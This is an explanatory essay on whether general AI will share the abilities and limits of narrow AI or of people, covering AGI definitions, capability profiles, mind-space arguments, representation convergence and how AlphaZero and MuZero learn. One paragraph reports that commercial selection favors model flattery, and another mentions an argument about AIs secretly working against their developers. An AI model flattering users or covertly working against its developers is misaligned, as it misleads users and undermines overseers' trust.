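# Whether General AI Should Be Expected to Have the Abilities and Limits of Narrow AI

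## Narrow AI, general AI and capability profiles

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or spotting faulty parts on a production line. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Some narrow systems are far better than any person at their one task and useless at everything else. An AGI might have a similarly uneven mix of abilities, a mix more like a person's, or one that resembles neither. Which of these to expect depends partly on facts about machines and partly on what people mean by "human-level".

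In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a technology company that announces a new AI and invites people to test it. A tester asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the AI cannot do these things because it is human-level, and most people cannot do them either.

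This sounds like an excuse because the company has confused two ideas. "Human-level" describes how much a system can do, while "human-like" describes the pattern of what it does well and badly, and perhaps also how it does it. Researchers who define AGI mostly require only that it be human-level. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that a definition should concern what a system can accomplish, not its process, so an AGI need not think as people do. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than a human at many of them, since its skills are unlikely to all reach human level at the same time.

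Yampolskiy himself goes further and concludes that people are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Narrow systems already do some tasks that no unaided human could learn, such as estimating a person's face from a recording of their speech, or their age and smoking status from an image of the retina. People therefore don't meet the definition, and neither does an AI restricted to human domains and human capacity. A true AGI would have the abilities of every possible narrow AI, and Yampolskiy accepts that this makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing.

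Yampolskiy's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on his definition of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also objects to calling human intelligence general, but most definitions of AGI require much less than his. Under his definition, an AGI would match a chess engine at chess simply because a system that couldn't would not count as an AGI. We can't infer anything from this about the machines that engineers are likely to build. His observation that human abilities cover only part of what it is possible to learn still holds under other definitions.

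### Performance and learning

Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, are clear cases of narrow AI. Morris and colleagues rate both as superhuman, meaning better than all people at the task. A general model is one trained model that people use for many kinds of task, and the large language models of 2026 are the main example. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, similarly describes a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU's guidelines exclude even very large models if they are specialized for, say, gaming or weather forecasting and lack broader capabilities.

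A general model may still fall well short of AGI. How far short depends on the definition, and there are two main families.

Performance-based definitions classify a system by what it can already do. Morris and colleagues call a system a "Competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Higher grades require performance at the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally above everyone. Each grade sets a minimum for most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some of them. The approach has practical appeal, because asking for more can seem pedantic if a system does expert work across many paid occupations. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which is chosen by the party making the claim.

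Other definitions are based instead on what a system could learn to do. Murray Shanahan, quoted by Morris and colleagues, defined AGI as an unspecialized AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. He argues that developers with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they like at one task without making it any better at the next. He gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can expect that person to learn other things too. We can't expect the same of a chess program, because the general ability that produced its skill belonged to its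 programmers.

The two kinds of definition can lead to opposite conclusions. If developers trained a system in every existing occupation but it could learn nothing afterwards, it might do very well on a test of current performance, but it would fail Chollet's test. A newborn child would fail the performance test and pass Chollet's.

### Four profiles

Neither kind of definition gives much detail about a system's strengths and weaknesses. Researchers describe these with a capability profile, which gives the system's level on each of a list of abilities, usually measured against a group of people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, give the example of a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of past attempts is little help in predicting the next jump unless we also know how high the bars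 were, but if the athlete can clear two metres at most, we can predict failure at three. To find similar limits for an AI system, they rate every test item from 0 to 5 for the demand it makes on each of 18 cognitive capabilities, then infer the level of demand at which the system's performance breaks down.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A large sample of people would take the same tests as the AI under the same conditions, and the AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

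A simple list of abilities might include chess, arithmetic, factual knowledge, reading, recognizing objects, planning a day's errands, and learning an unfamiliar card game. A chess engine's profile has a single peak at chess, far above the world champion, and zero for everything else. It cannot even discuss the games it plays. A pocket calculator's profile has the same shape, with the peak at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI, which illustrates that a machine can far outperform people at a task without having anything most of us would call intelligence.

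An educated adult's best abilities fall far below these peaks. The adult plays poor chess, needs pencil and paper for 317 times 913, and knows a small fraction of what is in an encyclopedia. But the adult's floor, the level of their weakest abilities, is notably high. The same adult can read a letter, recognize a cup half hidden behind a kettle, get round the shops before they close and pick up a card game in an evening. People do differ, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that someone good at chess may be weak at tennis. But Prunty and colleagues note that employers can concentrate on specialist skills when they hire, because adult candidates usually share the basic capacities to perceive, reason and communicate. An AI system cannot be assumed to have these capacities.

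A 2026 language model is strong across much of the list, with several peaks and some sudden drops. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on web-based tasks in the style of a children's intelligence test and compared the results with the norms for seven-year-olds. The model scored 5.3 standard deviations above the average child in knowledge and in working memory, but 2 below in visual and abstract reasoning and 1.4 below in processing speed. Its overall score was about 2.1 above, equivalent to an IQ of 131, which would suggest a bright child but doesn't describe the model's ability in any one area. The exact numbers are uncertain, because no real population of children reaches the top scores and some of the low ones may reflect trouble with operating a web page. Later models may also have filled some of the gaps. Still, no child has a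 profile like this. Such profiles are usually called "jagged", meaning that the strengths and weaknesses fall in very different places from those of people.

Human ability looks even partly because it is measured against other people. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose a scale based on percentiles in a human sample. A person at the median in every faculty would, by construction, have a flat profile on such a scale. That person would still be far worse than a calculator at long multiplication, but the scale would not show it.

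Results also depend on whether a model is tested alone or with its tools. A trained model on its own may get a long multiplication wrong, even though the computer running it performs enormous numbers of multiplications every second, because the model has no automatic access to that arithmetic. Connecting the model to a calculator program closes the gap. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

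### Which people?

The company in Yampolskiy's story defends its product by comparing it with most people, but how well the product rates depends heavily on who it is compared with. An AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 is no worse than the average adult working in their head, but it is worse than someone who practices mental arithmetic and much worse than the best person in the world at it. It is not a serious candidate for the work of an accounting firm, which has computers. With a phone, even the average adult can get the answer, 289,421, in a few seconds, which is why Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the AI.

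Published definitions differ on which humans an AI should be compared with. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a single well-educated adult. They explicitly reject using the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults, and they distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI". Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, which in practice means a different group for every task, so only people who are literate and fluent in English count when the task is writing English. The most demanding of these definitions, which AI Impacts reports from surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022, requires machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It compares AI with a whole workforce, each specialist at his or her own job, and includes price.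 An AI that could replace one person for ten billion dollars a year might be human-level in ability, but it would be too expensive to put anyone out of work.

Morris and colleagues set a more demanding standard than the word "competent" suggests. To equal the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, a system would have to match an average radiologist, an average tax lawyer, an average translator from Finnish and many others. Its performance in each field could be unremarkable by professional standards, but no human has ever come close to such breadth.

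Some of the disagreement over whether AGI already exists comes from the same source. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are general intelligences by any standard that individual humans meet. Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, that no individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so it is unreasonable to ask this of a machine. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. Agreeing on a comparison group would not settle that dispute, which is about evidence. But anyone comparing the models with an organization rather than a person would find the claim of Chen and his co-authors implausible before looking at any benchmark. *The Relativity of AGI*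 (2026) concludes that "human-level" cannot define AGI in any formal sense, because people vary so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. This seems right for formal definitions, but for most practical purposes it is enough to specify which people are meant and which tools they have.

### Peaks, gaps and human limits

Asking whether an AGI will be "like a chess engine" or "like a person" runs together three questions, which can have different answers.

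One question is whether a general AI would be as far above people at many or all tasks as Stockfish is at chess. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues leave this open, because they set a minimum level of ability but no maximum.

Another question is whether a general AI would have the narrowness and strange failures of present systems. The definitions exclude a system that is useless outside one task, but they allow occasional failures. Morris and colleagues expect that a system will have to pass a very high percentage of tasks to count as general, but probably not 100%, so it could still fail a few tasks in ways that would astonish us in a person.

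The last concerns human limits such as forgetting, slow arithmetic and biased judgment. Chen and his co-authors cite these limits to defend language models, which sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. They argue that people have false memories and cognitive biases, yet we still call them intelligent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks general intelligence must be free of error, but it gives no reason to expect machines to make the same errors as people.

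A person with a calculator gains a superhuman peak in arithmetic and no new gaps, but still forgets names. A chess engine has a superhuman peak and is narrow, but it does not lose its place in a long calculation because of tiredness. A language model could know more facts than any scholar, yet miscount the chairs in a photograph and repeat a prejudice it had picked up from human writing. The product in Yampolskiy's story has no peaks, no strange gaps and every ordinary human limit. Such a system is coherent, though building it would probably take deliberate effort.

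## The space of possible minds

One common reason for expecting an AGI to be unlike people is that human minds are only one kind among a great many possible ones. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, set out this idea in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Adults differ from infants, chimpanzees differ from mice, and even identical computers differ greatly if they run different programs. Sloman thought there were many sharp divisions between such systems, so the space would have "not two but many extremes" rather than a single split or a smooth scale from thermostats to people.

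Sloman suggested mapping the space by listing what different systems can and cannot do, then working out which mechanisms give them those abilities. A capability profile is a modest version of such a list. On a single scale of intelligence, we would have to rank a chess engine above or below a person, and neither seems right. In Sloman's space, we can give them different positions without ranking them.

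In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) uses the title phrase, which comes from Sloman, to cover the animals on Earth, extraterrestrial life, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every sort of AI we might build. He is mainly interested in consciousness, and he suggests that a machine could have some of the properties that tend to occur together in people without having the others. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings yet have no emotions and be incapable of suffering. A machine can also have one ability without others that people have, as a chess engine does.

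Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, maps this space as a sphere in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. All of humanity fits into a tiny dot inside the sphere. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that are smarter than us but still recognizably people, and around that is a larger region of whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere includes AIs stranger than any of these. The sphere is part of a still larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection and, arguably, AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, so asking what "AIs" will do is a bit like asking about everything that isn't a duck.

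Yudkowsky supports this by counting only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A string of a trillion bits can take 2^1,000,000,000,000 different values, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim that all minds do something has roughly that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

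This is good advice, but the number of possible minds makes it sound stronger than it is, because the chances are not independent. A law of logic that rules something out for one design may rule it out for all of them. For instance, no mind in Yudkowsky's set could have memorized a patternless list of two trillion bits, since the list would not fit into the mind's specification. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by speaking only of logically consistent properties.

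In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) tries to make the space of possible minds mathematically precise. If materialism is true, he argues, software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind. We can then treat minds as programs that show intelligence when they run in a suitable body or virtual environment. Every program is a string of binary digits, so every mind corresponds to a whole number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy takes one whose favorite number is N, copies it, changes the favorite number to N + 1, and repeats. Another proof creates new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on. He describes the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived as a small subset, of constant size, in an infinite landscape.

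These proofs show less variety than one might think. Changing only a human mind's favorite number gives infinitely many human-like minds. Since there are also infinitely many strange minds, the fraction of possible minds that are human-like depends on the order in which we count them. Similarly, half of all whole numbers are even if we count in the usual order, but we could list them so that only one in every thousand is even.

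### From the size of the space to a prediction

The argument from mind space to AGI is that the space of possible minds is vast and human minds occupy a tiny part of it, so an AI need not resemble us. This much is sound, and a chess engine is enough to prove it. It is also useful, because people often predict what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place. For example, the fact that people lose their tempers and forget telephone numbers is not enough reason to expect that an AGI will.

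It is tempting to go further and conclude that an AI is *unlikely* to resemble us, but this does not follow. Let p(m) be the probability that the first AGI has design m, and let H be the set of human-like designs. Then

P(the first AGI is human-like) = sum of p(m) over all m in H.

The probability that an AI will be human-like equals the human-like share of all possible designs only if every design is equally likely to be built, and nobody builds AI by picking programs at random. Similarly, there are about 10^143 ways to arrange a hundred characters using the 26 letters and a space, and almost all of them are gibberish. We still expect to find sentences in a book because writers don't choose their letters at random.

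The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes a similar objection in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. She asks how anyone has established a measure on mind space (a rule that gives each region a size) that isn't totally arbitrary. The human-like region may look negligible if we count programs, but it looks much bigger if we count the large collections of training data that developers actually have, because most of them are full of human writing. Belrose also rejects the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. She was criticizing a different counting argument, about whether AIs would secretly work against their developers, but that argument relies on the same step from numbers of possibilities to probabilities.

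In his essay, Yudkowsky says only that two AIs *might* be very different, and he recommends asking what follows from the makeup of a particular mind.

Chess engines, like human minds, occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds. If that were a reason to doubt that an AGI will resemble people, it would be an equally good reason to doubt that it will resemble Stockfish, and we would have to predict a machine unlike anything we know. The size of these regions supports none of these predictions. Stockfish proves that engineers can give a machine one superhuman skill and nothing else, but it doesn't show what they will get when they try to build something general.

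Restricting the count to general minds would exclude most programs but could still leave an unimaginably large number. Suppose generality imposed a billion separate requirements, each of which ruled out half of the remaining designs. Of Yudkowsky's 2^1,000,000,000,000 possibilities, 2^999,000,000,000 would be left. To get any further, we have to ask how developers arrive at the designs they build.

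### What shapes animals and language models

In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman recommends studying designs together with "niches", the sets of requirements that different minds meet. He thinks the space of artificial designs is larger than that of biological ones because it is less constrained. But each actual machine still has to meet somebody's requirements, and these differ from those animals had to meet.

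In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy regards this as the most important difference between animals and language models, more important than that between brain tissue and computer chips. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, reproduce, and deal with allies and rivals. In Karpathy's view, these pressures produced several features of animal minds, including fear, disgust, curiosity, play, and the large share of mental effort that goes into understanding others.

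Most of a language model's training, by contrast, consists of imitating human text. Developers then reward the model for solving assigned problems, which encourages it to identify the kind of task and find ways to score well. Companies also test different versions on the public and keep those that bring users back, which favors flattery. Karpathy says that commercial evolution shapes these systems much more than biological evolution does.

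He uses the same contrast to explain why language models are more jagged than animals. An animal faces many tasks, some of them against opponents, and failure at any one can be fatal. This raises the minimum level of its abilities. Miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is not fatal to a language model, so there is much less pressure to remove every weakness.

This seems broadly right, but it makes animals sound more general than they are. Evolution raised humans' minimum ability only on tasks that affected survival or reproduction, which did not include long multiplication. Companies have good reason to fix failures that customers notice. If Karpathy is right, the most persistent gaps should be in tasks that human text rarely covers, developers do not train for, and few customers complain about. His essay includes no measurements of this.

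On Karpathy's account, we should not expect a language model to have the same abilities and limits as either a chess engine or a human. Developers select a chess engine only for winning games, while a language model learns to imitate text on almost every subject people write about. Karpathy describes language models as humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence, but he adds that the contact is muddled because the models have absorbed so much human writing.

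### Reasons to expect convergence

Different starting points can still lead to similar designs if the requirements are similar enough. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, since a lens that focuses light onto a sheet of receptors is a good way to see. Yudkowsky notes that freely rotating wheels are known to have evolved three times. One of them, ATP synthase, is a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Two minds may likewise be similar because they met the same problem or because they have a common origin. Only the first reason would lead us to expect the same similarity in a mind with a different origin.

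Two designs can converge on the same ability without sharing the same defects. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes independently, but vertebrates have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, and octopuses do not.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging too. A network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. According to the hypothesis, as networks become larger and more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned only from pictures and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

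To test this, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, 1,024 pairs in all. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision model represented as most similar to that picture, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that caption. They then checked how far the two lists of ten overlapped. For two models A and B, the score is

score = (1/n) × sum over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

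where n is the number of pairs, k is the length of the lists (here ten), and N_A(i) is the set of items that model A places closest to item i. Two identical representations would score 1, and two unrelated ones about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement was only about 0.16, meaning the two lists had between one and two items in common. That is about sixteen times what chance would produce but far from a shared representation, and they leave open whether to call it strong. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did.

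Their main explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each task added to a model's training narrows the choice. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best of the remaining representations, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions when several would fit the data. Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealized world in which every picture or phrase corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. In the idealized world, such a network ends up measuring the similarity of two observations a and b, up to a constant, by

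log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

or how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. This quantity is the same whether the network observes the events through pictures or through words. Real pictures and words do not match up so neatly, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Language may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech.

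The argument applies only to systems that developers optimize for many tasks. A special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts, or with representations that have little to do with reality. So if the hypothesis is correct, generality should make an AGI less like a chess engine and more like other general systems, which may include human brains. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that representations in neural networks partly match activity in the brain, and that the arrangement of colors a model learns from text alone is close to the way people perceive them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) infers from the hypothesis that larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that learn from several kinds of data should match brain recordings better. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) likewise treats a growing match with the brain as a prediction of the hypothesis.

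### How far the agreement goes

Few researchers doubt that models converge to some extent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but leaves open what the models are converging toward. Researchers mostly dispute how detailed the agreement between models is and what causes it.

Some of the apparent agreement came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several common measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also get higher scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers give more chances of a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure how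 high scores go by chance, then corrected for it. On one popular measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 when they measured the overlap of nearest neighbors, so the models increasingly agreed about which items were close to each other, but not about how close they were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond near neighbors. The study joined all the items in each representation into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and compared the trees. More capable models agreed more on which items were linked, but this trend faded as the comparison also required the lengths of the links to match.

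The small size of the test is a more serious problem. If a collection has only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbors because it contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection with so many cars, for example, the vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so the measure alone does not explain the fall.

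When Koepke and colleagues let the lists of neighbors grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language did hold steady. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they consider even the "local" agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues fairly coarse. Among newer language models, they found that agreement with vision had leveled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose, although the original trend partly continued on older tests of text prediction and common sense. They compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular creature perceives it, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes.

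The cause of the agreement matters as much as its extent. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that they were more alike before training (a similarity score of 0.864) than after it (0.612). Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their common architecture. The scores come from one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact numbers may not mean much. Still, language models have a good deal in common by descent, like organisms that inherited the same ATP synthase, because they share an architecture and learn from much of the same text.

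The sciences provide better evidence of independent convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty models that receive molecules in very different forms, such as strings of symbols, graphs and the positions of atoms in space. The models' representations were highly aligned, and models that predict how atoms interact became more alike as they became more accurate. Shared human opinions are unlikely to explain this. Good models' representations aligned closely for inputs similar to their training data, but the pattern was different for unfamiliar inputs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict an environment and also reports support for convergence, within limits set by the architecture.

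*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that none of this shows that models are recovering the structure of reality, because they could be learning the same spurious correlations. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as a philosophical claim. It matters less for predicting what an AGI will be like, since two systems can resemble each other whether or not either represents reality correctly.

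Similar representations do not guarantee similar abilities. The models in *Convergence Without Understanding* represented their inputs in similar ways but still reasoned differently. Evidence of similar representations gives us some reason to expect a general AI to divide the everyday world into roughly the broad categories that people use, but we can infer very little from it about how well the AI would reason with those categories, how much it would remember or where it would fail.

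Developers' choices may also explain some of AI's resemblance to people. Huh and colleagues point out that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Those choices can change, and Karpathy observes that developers increasingly follow text imitation with training that rewards models for solving problems. As more of a model's training takes this form, human text should influence the model less, and its training has more in common with that of programs that learn to win games.

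## How game-playing systems work, and where they fail

Programs that learn to win board games are the clearest examples of AI systems that are very good at one kind of task and much weaker at everything else. Older chess programs, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied on knowledge that strong players and programmers put in by hand. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced two programs that didn't need this knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero used almost the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess.

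### The network and the search

Both programs contain a neural network with two outputs. For a board position s, the network computes

(p, v) = f(s).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, used as a first guess at what to play. The number v is an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program could just play the move with the highest probability, but it plays far better if it looks ahead first. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. For each move a, the search stores the network's probability P(a), the number of times it has tried the move N(a), and the average value Q(a) of the positions that followed. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the search always follows the move with the highest value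 of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)),

where "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in that position and c is a constant. Q(a) favors moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits, divided among three moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
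|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The search tries B next, even though A has a better average and a higher probability, because it has already tried A more often. It then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and so on, until it reaches a position for the first time. The network evaluates that position. If the value is 0.48 for the player choosing between A, B and C, B's average rises to (4 × 0.08 + 0.48) / 5 = 0.16, and the search will pick B again. If the value is −0.32, B's average falls to zero and the search goes back to A.

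When the search ends, the program chooses a move based on how many times the search visited each one. Looking ahead makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When it played its network's first guess without searching, its rating was 3,055.

### Learning from self-play

The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, running a search before every move, and keeps three things from each position: the position itself, the share of visits each move received (π), and the eventual result for the player to move (z). Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

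(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's share of visits to each move. Suppose the search in the example made 800 visits, with 240 to A, 520 to B and 40 to C, so that π is 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. With the network's original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this term is about 1.05. It would drop to 0.79 if they matched π. The last term discourages very large parameters, and λ sets how strongly.

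This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to imitate the search, so its guesses improve, which in turn improves the next search. The results of the games keep the training directed at winning.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days over 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, a program trained partly on human games, by 89 to 11.

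Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate games between people. It predicted expert human moves better than the self-taught network did, but played Go worse. The self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. Beginners soon learn about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

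### A general method without a general system

AlphaZero showed that the method was not specific to Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero used the same algorithm and network architecture for all three games, with almost no tuning for each. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. During the chess training, 5,000 specialized chips generated games at the same time, which amounts to about five years of work for a single chip.

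In a 1,000-game chess match, AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its network was evidently very good at selecting which positions to examine.

However, DeepMind trained three separate AlphaZero networks, one for each game. Each started from random parameters, so the shogi network could not use anything the chess network had learned about sacrifice or attack. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. The networks do not even have the same inputs and outputs. According to the earlier AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,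 2017), the chess network takes in an 8 by 8 board and rates 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes in a 19 by 19 board and rates 362.

AlphaZero was therefore a general method, at least for games of this type, that produced narrow systems. People sometimes describe it as one program that mastered three games, which is true of the algorithm, but each trained system played only one game. In the DeepMind blog post *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called the program an important step towards flexible AI, but wrote that very highly skilled systems often failed at "even slightly modified tasks".

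### What MuZero changed

AlphaZero learned its strategy from scratch, but its programmers gave it the rules, which its search used to work out the board position after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor, MuZero, which replaced the rules in the search with a learned model.

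MuZero's first function turns an observation, such as a board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. Training adjusts these functions only to better predict rewards, results and the moves that the search selects. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to contain a picture of the board or anything else irrelevant to choosing a move.

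MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, and it beat the previous best method in 42. Its learned model was less reliable in the Atari games, where more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. In Go, however, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to a hundred times that used in training.

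MuZero imagined future moves without being given the rules, but it needed a working copy of each game, with the rules enforced, to practice on. That copy supplied the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions MuZero imagined, along with the real scores and results. Each game required its own training run, so MuZero extended the method to more kinds of game but did not produce a single system that could play them all.

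### What self-play depends on

Board games suit this kind of training unusually well, partly because a computer can simulate them very quickly. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. It could not have done this if finding out the effect of each move took a week in a laboratory. MuZero plans with a learned model instead of a simulator, but it needs a great deal of real experience to learn that model.

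Because games are easy to simulate, systems can also practice almost without limit. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, about 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 60 years. Even a version of MuZero designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of non-stop play. Self-play provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, which is hard to arrange in most other activities.

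The result must also be clear. A computer can tell on its own whether a finished chess game is a win, a loss or a draw. Go is slightly harder to score, because players normally agree on which stones are dead before counting. The standard human rules do not give a definite score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can always apply.

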